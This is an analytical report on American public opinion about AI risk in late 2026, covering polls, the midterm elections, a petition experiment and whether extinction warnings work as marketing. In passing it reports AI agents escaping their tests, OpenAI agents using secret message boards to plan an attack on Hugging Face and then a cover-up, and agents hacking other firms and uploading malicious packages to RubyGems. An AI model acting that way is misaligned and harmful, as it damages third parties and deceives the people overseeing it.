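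### Did the concern last?

The evidence from October is too limited to show whether public concern rose, but it does show that many Americans were still worried about AI a month after Coxon's post. On 8 October, Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and that the worries crossed party lines. A day earlier, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarised a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought that the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

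It is tempting to treat the 64% as an increase, because in March 2026 Blue Rose Research had found 57% who thought AI was moving too fast. But Blue Rose let people say they weren't sure, and 15% did. Among those who gave an opinion, the share was

57 / 85 ≈ 67%,

slightly higher than the October figure. The two pollsters may also have described the alternatives differently. Even on the less cautious comparison, the public was mostly uneasy about AI's speed six months before the September warnings.

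The drop in concern after 2023 is a reason to expect at least some of the alarm to fade. YouGov's figure was ten points lower twenty months after the first open letter, though nothing had made AI obviously safer. Polls taken while a story leads the news partly measure how much it is on people's minds. But people may remember an event longer than a forecast. In 2023 the public had mainly heard predictions, while in 2026 it had also heard about AI agents that escaped and attacked another company.

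The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center could find out whether concern rose by repeating questions it asked in two surveys before the warnings. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports both surveys, which share a core set of questions. The first polled 1,330 adults in February and March, and the second polled 1,320 in June and July. Both used a panel recruited by random sampling, which avoids some of the problems of polling people who volunteer.

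### One rise and several possible causes

Even perfectly matched polls from July and late September couldn't show on their own how much each of several possible causes contributed to any rise in concern. Between those dates, Americans could see a resignation letter from an AI researcher, reports of AI agents attacking the company Hugging Face, Amodei's call to slow down, and hundreds of campaign advertisements about data centres. AI itself was also improving faster, by Amodei's account.

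The public heard about the warnings and the incidents together. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that covers both. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, describes British journalists going "round and round" the Hugging Face story while experts put the chance of destruction at one in ten or higher. The incidents were also in the news before Coxon resigned. In August, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* mentioned in passing that AI had escaped its tests, as though readers already knew about it.

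The order of events can rule out some explanations. If the incidents were the main cause, concern should have started rising in the summer. If the warnings were the main cause, it should have jumped after 8 September, especially among people who had heard of them. If better AI was the main cause, concern should have risen gradually, and most among people who use AI a lot. Heavy users were already the most worried group in April 2023, when 63% of them feared that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. That gap could reflect age as much as experience, because adults under 30 were twice as worried as those over 65.

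Detecting a sudden rise in concern would take far more interviews than any published poll included. Interviewing 300 people a day would give a pollster about 2,100 responses a week, enough to detect a change of a little over 3 points from one week to the next. Comparing countries could also help. Britain had no midterm campaign, so the rise in worry that YouGov reported there can't be due to American political advertising. But Britons heard the same warnings and read about the same incidents as Americans, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two.

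The causes may also have had much of their effect only in combination. If, for example, the warnings alone would have raised concern by 2 points and the incidents alone by 3, but together they raised it by 12, the extra 7 points could not be attributed to either one separately. Engagious' focus groups suggest that something like this is realistic, since an account of the Hugging Face incident made a danger plausible when executives' warnings had not. Amodei's essay cited both that incident and AI's faster progress, so a reader alarmed by the essay was responding to a warning, an incident and an advance in AI at once.

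## Does greater concern change what people demand or how they vote?

Worrying people about AI can make them more likely to say politicians should act, but there is little evidence that it changes how they rank issues or vote. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Americans voted directly on AI mainly in local ballots about data centres. Many politicians acted on AI safety anyway, at least partly because they expected voters to care.

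### Fear of extinction barely changes the ranking

In the poll that Jain ran for the magazine The Argument before the September 2026 warnings, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, 6% put AI among their two top issues, and about 2% did both. The share who put AI in their top two was therefore

2 / 27 ≈ 7% among those who thought extinction likely, and

4 / 73 ≈ 5% among everyone else.

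So people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority. If warnings convinced every remaining voter, and those voters then behaved like the people who already expected extinction, the share with AI among their top two issues would rise only from 6% to about 7%. The link could be stronger than this, because rounding means the true figure for those who already expected extinction could be as high as 11%, but about nine in ten of them would still have put two other issues first.

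Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that public opinion can then change quickly. Jain's example is the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which had guaranteed a right to abortion. Polls had shown that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. He also points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make an exception for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This is weak evidence, because protecting factory jobs was popular long before AI.

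If visible danger is what moves voters, AI should have climbed the rankings after the Hugging Face incident and the September 2026 warnings.

### Where AI ranked in October

No pollster seems to have repeated Jain's question after September. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, collects the nearest comparisons, which come from Reuters/Ipsos and New York Times/Siena polls.

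| Poll | What voters named | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Their two top issues | 6% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | The most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Times/Siena, October 2026, national | The issue that mattered most to their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% |
| Times/Siena, October 2026, battleground states | The same | Under 1% |

The October results are compatible with no change in voters' interest since the spring, but they rule out a large rise. The percentages may have fallen only because the questions differed. Jain let people choose two issues. If half of those who chose AI had put it first, 3% would have named it as their top issue, the same as in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Times/Siena poll asked people about their vote, not the country's problems, and gave them no list to remind them of AI.

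Reuters/Ipsos did ask about the country's most important problem before the warnings, but its August results can't show a trend either, because they had no category for AI. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 adults from 21 to 24 August. Someone worried about AI would have had to choose "other", which 7% of all respondents chose, or a related answer such as "economy, unemployment, and jobs".

Hashim and colleagues think AI's rank is remarkable for an issue that affected almost nobody's vote in 2024. AI ranked above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and above crime, gun policy and racism in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states. But issues near the bottom of these lists have similar percentages. In August, crime, education and the environment each had 2%, so one percentage point could move an issue above all three.

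Other issues dominated the election. On polling day, about four in ten voters told the AP Voter Poll that the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for everything else. The poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026), so sampling error can't explain why AI wasn't among the top issues.

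### Why almost everyone supports safety rules

Voters who rank AI low as an issue still want rules for it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development, and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 91% said guardrails for AI were important, including 74% who said they were very important. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

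The question about standards mentioned a drawback, slower development. But 77% of respondents (47 plus 30) wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so for most people this was a benefit. Only those who did not want a slowdown had to give something up to support the standards. At least 9% of Americans (86 minus 77) seem to have done so, by backing them without choosing to slow or stop development.

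People also didn't need to fear for humanity's survival to support the standards. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about survival, so at least 13% of Americans, about half of those who weren't concerned, supported the standards anyway. Because support is already this high among people who aren't afraid, more fear can't add much to it. Greater fear could still make supporters more insistent, or move them from wanting a slowdown to wanting a stop.

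A voter can also tell a pollster that she supports safety standards, cheaper medicine and lower taxes without having to say which she would give up. A harder question would be whether she wants Congress to spend its first month on AI or on prices. When pollsters asked what the next Congress should focus on, voters in both parties chose costs and Iran, according to the Associated Press's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026).

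Support can also depend on details that the question leaves out. In Jain's poll, voters were willing to back a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the problems people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, warned against reading much into this, noting that the answer depends on whether people imagine an income of $50,000 or $15,000. Questions about safety standards have the same problem, because a respondent may picture a short checklist or a regulator that can ban a product she uses every day.

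### Do warnings make people sign petitions?

Experiments can test whether reading about AI changes what people demand and do. Menon and Zhang found that forecasts of job losses made people more worried but did not increase their support for policies. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave people a real petition to sign.

They surveyed 11,418 people in October and early November 2024: 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. A control group of 3,304 read nothing. The others read one of three statements by an invented politician about AI and automation, each three paragraphs long:

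- The **optimistic** statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology.
- The **pessimistic** statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The **balanced** statement called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and chose from nine policies. Finally, they could pick one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements, or decline to sign any. The survey ended with a link to the petition they had chosen.

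In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

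The pessimistic statement made more people want politicians to act but did not make people more willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one, which is the closest of the three to a warning.

The experiment could also have missed a small increase. With 2,650 readers of the pessimistic statement and 3,304 people in the control group, it could reliably detect a change in willingness to sign of about 3.6 points. Suppose that 55% of people who want intervention would sign something, compared with 27% of those who don't. Converting another 6.7% of readers would then raise the share willing to sign by

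0.067 × (55 − 27) ≈ 1.9 points,

about half of what the experiment could reliably detect. So the result doesn't show that demand and action are unconnected. It does show that a text has to change a lot of minds before it produces a noticeable amount of action.

The gap between intention and action was much larger than any effect of the statements. About 43% of participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did. Some of the others may have lost interest because the polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey. They also had to sign publicly on another website. Still, most people didn't follow through after a delay of only minutes, so saying that AI will affect one's vote several weeks later is surely no more reliable.

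Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic statement made people more likely to actually sign. The people who signed were the most committed participants, and 52% of them chose the balanced petition, which called for both promoting AI and protecting workers from it. Another 36% chose the pessimistic petition and 12% the optimistic one.

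The effects on policy also look more like priming than persuasion. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies. This suggests people were reacting to a politician talking about AI, whatever the message. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again around the turn of the year, they found no remaining effect on what people wanted from politicians.

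A more personal demonstration may have a larger effect. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Battiston and colleagues also cite Borwein and others, who found that AI and automation do less than offshoring to win votes for candidates who promise to protect workers. All of these studies concern jobs. A warning of extinction might affect demand differently, but apparently no experiment has given people such a warning, offered them a petition outside the survey, and counted the signatures.

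### Did AI decide votes in the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, by margins that surprised almost everyone. The next morning, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim wants strong AI laws, and in September he and his colleagues had called Trump's position on AI terrible policy and terrible politics in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (2026). His conclusion is somewhat more credible because he had good reason to credit AI with the result.

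Other journalists thought AI played a larger part. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

These accounts can be reconciled, because AI can influence a vote through another issue. A voter who blames a data centre for her electricity bill may tell a pollster that the economy decided her vote. Rankings of issues would then understate AI's effect. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) likewise think that AI was probably connected to the issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and anger at corruption.

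But that voter might have chosen the same candidate if nobody had built a data centre. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a YouGov survey of 3,915 likely voters from 27 to 30 October, 60% disapproved of Trump's performance as president, 46% called the economy poor, and 66% said petrol prices were rising where they lived. The president's party could well have lost heavily for reasons like these even if AI had played no part.

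Voters who wanted to punish one party over AI also had no obvious choice. In a Times/Siena poll published a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI, which was the only good result for Republicans in the poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

A small group of committed voters can still matter. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political committees that support AI safety, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI to abortion and gun safety, which most voters never ranked in their top five but which could swing elections. How far this applies to AI depends on which poll is right. Imagine a race with 100,000 voters in which 3% care most about AI, and a fifth of those switch to the other main candidate because of it. Each switch takes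 a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by

100,000 × 0.03 × 0.20 × 2 = 1,200 votes, or 1.2 points.

That would decide a close race. If only 0.5% care most about AI, the margin changes by 200 votes, which would rarely change the result. Both figures hold only if everyone switches in the same direction.

Ballot measures were the clearest votes on AI, because each covered one subject and people could vote on it without abandoning their party. Over 30 measures to restrict data centres passed, according to Hashim. This fits the polls. In the *National Pre-election Study*, 52% of likely voters thought new data centres were bad for the country and 26% thought they were good. Opposition to an AI data centre in people's own communities was higher, at 72%, in a poll described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But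 a vote against a data centre is weak evidence of concern about AI safety, because while some people may have wanted to slow AI down, others could have voted that way just for lower bills and less noise at night.

### Advertisements that nobody measured

Campaigns acted as if AI influenced votes. By early October, technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democrats' advertising spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime, according to Hashim and colleagues. But the subject tied for 19th among voters in the national Times/Siena poll.

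The Democrats' committee for House races also recommended the theme to its allies. It did so through messages posted on its website, because American law limits how closely a party can coordinate with outside groups. In almost half of the key races, these messages mentioned AI and data centres, often accusing Republicans of supporting $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. One advertisement in Montana went much further and showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Some Republicans also used the issue, including a Trump-backed group that attacked Democrats over their ties to data centres.

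The best opportunity to measure an effect came on 29 October, when the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of advertisements in four competitive House districts, in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan (Curi 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*). The advertisements attacked the four Republicans who held these seats for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate later removed that part of the bill by 99 votes to 1.

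In polls that Tomorrow Together had commissioned in the four districts, majorities said that candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote, and respondents trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable by 7 to 10 points. The earlier September poll had favored Republicans, but it asked a different question, so the difference may not reflect a change in opinion. A voter might trust Republicans to "handle" AI, including competition with China, and Democrats to be tough on executives. The polls also came from a group looking for a line of attack. And because saying that a candidate's position on AI doesn't matter can sound careless, the responses are weak evidence of how much it matters compared with prices.

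Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the effect of these advertisements. The results in the four districts don't show it, because Democrats gained ground across the country and the campaign began only five days before polling day, after many people had voted. Blue Rose Research's video tests don't show the effect on votes either, because they measured only support for Democrats. The group could have isolated the effect by choosing at random which neighbourhoods saw the advertisements and then comparing the votes.

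Election results are also a poor test of whether either side's spending worked. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), began with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives to discourage AI regulation. By mid-October it had reported no new donations for a whole quarter, while committees that favour safety rules had become a major source of funds, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Leading the Future then lost the only competitive race it had entered, in South Carolina, and the safety committees won many of theirs. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so a committee's record depends heavily on which party's candidates it supported.

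### Politicians who expected voters to care

Public concern can change policy without changing how anyone votes, if politicians believe it might change votes. Politicians rarely know why they won or lost, so they act on guesses about what voters will punish.

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin 2026) reported on 9 October that Democrats were already putting forward many competing plans for AI laws in the weeks before the election. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for much technology law, said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) reports that California's proposals after the election included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan added a category of catastrophic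 risk from self-improving AI to her bill after the election. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

These proposals address loss of control much more directly than the ballot measures, in which voters restricted data centres. Politicians responded to a wider unease about AI by proposing rules for the most powerful models. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that anger over familiar harms would lead to such rules.

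But the members of Congress who called for action in September may have had motives other than fear of voters. Some were probably frightened by the same warnings everyone else had heard. Others may have wanted money from the safety committees, or wanted to keep the industry's money from being used against them. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill in early 2027, partly because legislators now have less reason to fear the industry's committees. If he is right, the election will have changed AI policy even if AI did not influence the results.

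Support in Congress for safety rules could also disappear quickly if it rests on the belief that AI wins votes. A careful study showing that the advertisements did nothing might weaken that support, whatever the actual danger. And Trump, who called the fear of extinction a hoax, will still have to sign any bill unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override him.

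## Do warnings about AI's power serve the companies that build it?

Warnings that AI could end humanity may help AI companies attract investors, but there is little sign that they win over the public. The evidence differs depending on what critics mean when they call the warnings advertising. They can mean that the warnings make AI look more valuable, distract from present harms, or speed up an AI race by convincing investors and governments that AI is important.

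Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, points out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI is enormously expensive and its profits are still speculative, while OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He argues that to justify such sums, the companies need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could kill everyone makes it sound that powerful. Customers may also infer that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can handle everyday tasks such as email. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but he thinks Coxon's warning helps sell AI whether or not Coxon intended it to.

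In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article for the British magazine Prospect, Ball (2026) focuses more on the AI industry's authority than on its sales. He asks why a junior researcher's resignation caused such alarm when the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of the same danger in a 2014 book. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, helped by a long history of stories about intelligent machines and by its own myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He says this leads journalists to assume that the people who build AI must know best. For example, a BBC presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton said that a greater than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable".

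### What "criti-hype" means

The idea predates the September 2026 warnings. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin. Vinsel mainly meant academics and journalists who believe a company's boasts and then warn about the consequences. For example, a writer who warns that an app can control its users' minds has accepted the company's account of how well the app works.

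Others now use "criti-hype" differently. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) uses it to mean exaggerated self-criticism that technology companies use to promote their products. Replying that a particular critic has nothing to sell is a good answer to Jones but not to Vinsel, because a professor who owns no shares can repeat an inflated claim as easily as a chief executive can.

Whether the claim is inflated depends on what AI can do. Jones lists loss of control among the alarms that have never come true, but companies had already disclosed several small losses of control by the time he wrote. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes the largest, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used secret message boards they had built to plan the attack on Hugging Face and then a cover-up.

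Seymour makes a more philosophical objection, that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers describe it as having goals because this helps them predict its behaviour, but he says they then start treating those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This is a fair warning about language, but the danger remains, because Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether the agents wanted something or only behaved as if they did.

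### Do warnings make AI look more valuable?

Some analysts think so. In the week of Coxon's post, several told Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves and can no longer put off that spending. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence added that a company wants this kind of attention when it is preparing to sell shares. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, described a similar market that week, predicting that cybersecurity would become one of AI's next main uses.

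Other people Peck interviewed were less convinced. An S&P analyst said the end of civilisation doesn't come up in meetings with investors. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some feared the talk would backfire by prompting the White House to take a share of the company. So Peck's interviews are good evidence that the warnings didn't frighten many investors, but weaker evidence that they attracted any.

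The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* casts suspicion on the timing of Anthropic's funding round, which raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. But deals this large usually take longer than seventeen days to negotiate, and a company that raises money as often as Anthropic does will publish many things shortly before a funding round.

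Share prices moved the other way in September, although the cause was probably the call to slow down rather than the fear of extinction. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay on pacing AI, Nvidia fell by 3.36% and lost $176.6 billion in value, while the Nasdaq index fell by 0.56%, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). Nvidia had been worth about $5.26 trillion, so its loss beyond the general fall was about

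$5.26 trillion × (0.0336 − 0.0056) ≈ $147 billion.

Shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose on the same day. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it.

Nvidia had also lost about 5% over the previous four trading days, starting on the day of Coxon's post, so the warning gave it no visible boost, though other news could have caused the fall. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that critics mostly accuse, were not yet publicly traded, so share prices can't show what happened to their value.

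There is even less sign that fear attracts customers. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If warnings of extinction attracted customers, some advertisers would presumably have used them. In Merritt and colleagues' experiment, evidence that AI displaces workers made managers less willing to adopt it, even though that evidence implied the technology was powerful. A direct test would show investors or customers the same product with and without a warning and ask what they would pay, but nobody seems to have published one.

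### Do warnings hide present harms?

Albergotti (2026) argues in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval. The University of Zurich describes experiments that found no such effect on individual readers.

But those experiments can't answer a complaint Vinsel made in 2024. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his view that researchers who publicly deplore the harms of technology often choose to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, rather than the things that are hurting people now. Testing this would require looking at how researchers spend their time and what they would have studied otherwise.

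Ball thinks journalists hardly examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and no survey has measured that kind of attention either. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, shows how they could have done it. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, calls the extinction scenario a fantasy and says constant focus on such fantasies has made matters worse. Yet he defends Coxon against personal attacks and treats him as a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, because Coxon had worked there for about three years. Coxon can know what his colleagues fear without being able to forecast whether it will happen.

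The warnings also drew some attention to a present problem, the security of AI companies' own tests. Futrelle reports that Anthropic's agents had hacked four other companies and Meta's had hacked one. On 11 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, which hosts code used throughout the software industry. The researchers who discovered this said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages, but OpenAI called the agents' actions benign. Futrelle cites these incidents both as a reason for strict regulation now and as a sign of worse to come.

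### Do warnings feed a race?

A person who hears that AI could end humanity may conclude that nobody should build it, or that their own side should build it first. The history of the AI companies supports the second possibility. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Amodei, who shared those fears, later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. This history is the best evidence that alarm about AI leads people to race to build it, but it concerns a few founders and their backers, not the public.

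The New Republic's article argues that a company that stopped on its own would lose staff to competitors and see its valuation collapse, while China carried on. If that is right, ending the warnings about extinction wouldn't slow a race that has already started.

Governments have not generally responded to warnings by speeding up. Amodei observed in January 2026 that AI's opportunities had driven political decisions more than its risks had since 2025. He blamed this partly on a backlash against sensational warnings in earlier years. Vance's speech in Paris fits Amodei's account. Many members of Congress proposed restrictions in September 2026, when they were hearing a great deal about AI's dangers. Coxon himself told Fox News, in an interview quoted by The Daily Wire (2026), that an arms race would be disastrous and that countries had no choice but to cooperate.

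However, a government can believe that AI will be powerful without believing that it will be hard to control. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning. An official who expects AI to be powerful but controllable has a strong reason to want it sooner, especially if she expects China to get it too. Even Amodei wanted any slowdown to be limited so that Chinese models would not gain an advantage. Telling officials that AI is transformative, without explaining why it might escape control, may therefore be more likely to encourage a race than warning them about extinction would.

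### Sincerity and trust

The usual reply to the marketing objection is that many of those giving the warnings had nothing to gain. Coxon gave up his shares. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes him insisting that his post was "not a marketing stunt" and adding that many executives tone down in public the fears they express in private. Futrelle mentions two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, who left that week for METR, an AI safety organisation. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

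These resignations are good evidence of sincerity, but Seymour already accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio's argument doesn't depend on their motives. A sincere warning can still raise a company's value, but that benefit doesn't make the warning false, just as burglaries are real even though alarm companies profit from the fear of them.

Some of the accusers also have a commercial interest. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, claims that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important. He thinks they started warning about extinction in late 2023 because the mass unemployment they had predicted never came. Messer is an AI entrepreneur, so he benefits if readers believe his own forecast of the most magical period in history. He also cites a finding by Anthropic's economists that unemployment had not detectably risen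 among the workers most exposed to AI. The publication of that finding is hard to reconcile with his accusation, since a company that only wanted to exaggerate its technology's power would have had little reason to publish it.

If the warnings were meant to make the public trust AI companies, they did not achieve much. In the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had "not so much", which makes 74%. Only 3% trusted them a lot, and 21% had some trust. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least

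73 + 74 − 100 = 47%

of Americans were both concerned about survival and distrustful of the people building AI. They evidently didn't need to trust those leaders to share the fear.

A single measurement of trust can't show whether the warnings lowered it. The companies were already in a panic about public hostility to AI before Coxon resigned, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026). Low trust also doesn't refute the objection that the warnings are marketing, because an investor may dislike Amodei and still want to own part of Anthropic.

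Distrust could also weaken the warnings. Solnit notes that some people took Coxon's post for a publicity stunt, which she sees as a sign of how poor the industry's reputation is. People who take a warning for a sales pitch may discount both the claim that AI is powerful and the claim that it is dangerous.

Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, expects a company's frankness about the risks to make people more anxious, though the company might hope to calm them by looking responsible. When the head of a leading company says that AI could advance faster than our ability to control it, people wonder whether anyone can develop and enforce safeguards in time. The argument is plausible, but Quinnipiac's results only partly support it, because people's expectations for their own daily lives had barely changed since March.

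### Transformative AI without superintelligence at the centre

People can also believe that AI will transform society without making superintelligence the centre of policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. Two of them argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that a technology can be "normal" and still transform society, as electricity did. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species.

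Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down, such as regulation and professional habits. Many AI chief executives take only the power seriously, for instance when they predict a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's strongest critics share this view, because they rely mainly on slowing AI's progress to keep society safe. This resembles Vinsel's complaint that critics borrow their picture of a technology from the people selling it. People at the opposite extreme see the bottlenecks clearly but treat existing institutions as fixed and insist that AI fit around them.

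Medicine illustrates the position in between. An enthusiast may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials will take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the trials but should also ask how drug testing could become faster without becoming less safe.

They also take the risks seriously, including the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. That result may not last. They acknowledge this by planning to repeat the tests with better models, and Amodei wrote in September that AI was already increasingly helping to build its successors. They regard alignment as only one of many defences and want far more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

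These three researchers show that a well-informed person can believe firmly in transformative AI and still not want what many safety campaigners want, though three people can't show how common this combination of beliefs is among the public. Their view would also make poor advertising, because an AI company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation would rather not tell investors that its revenue depends on how quickly hospitals and regulators change.
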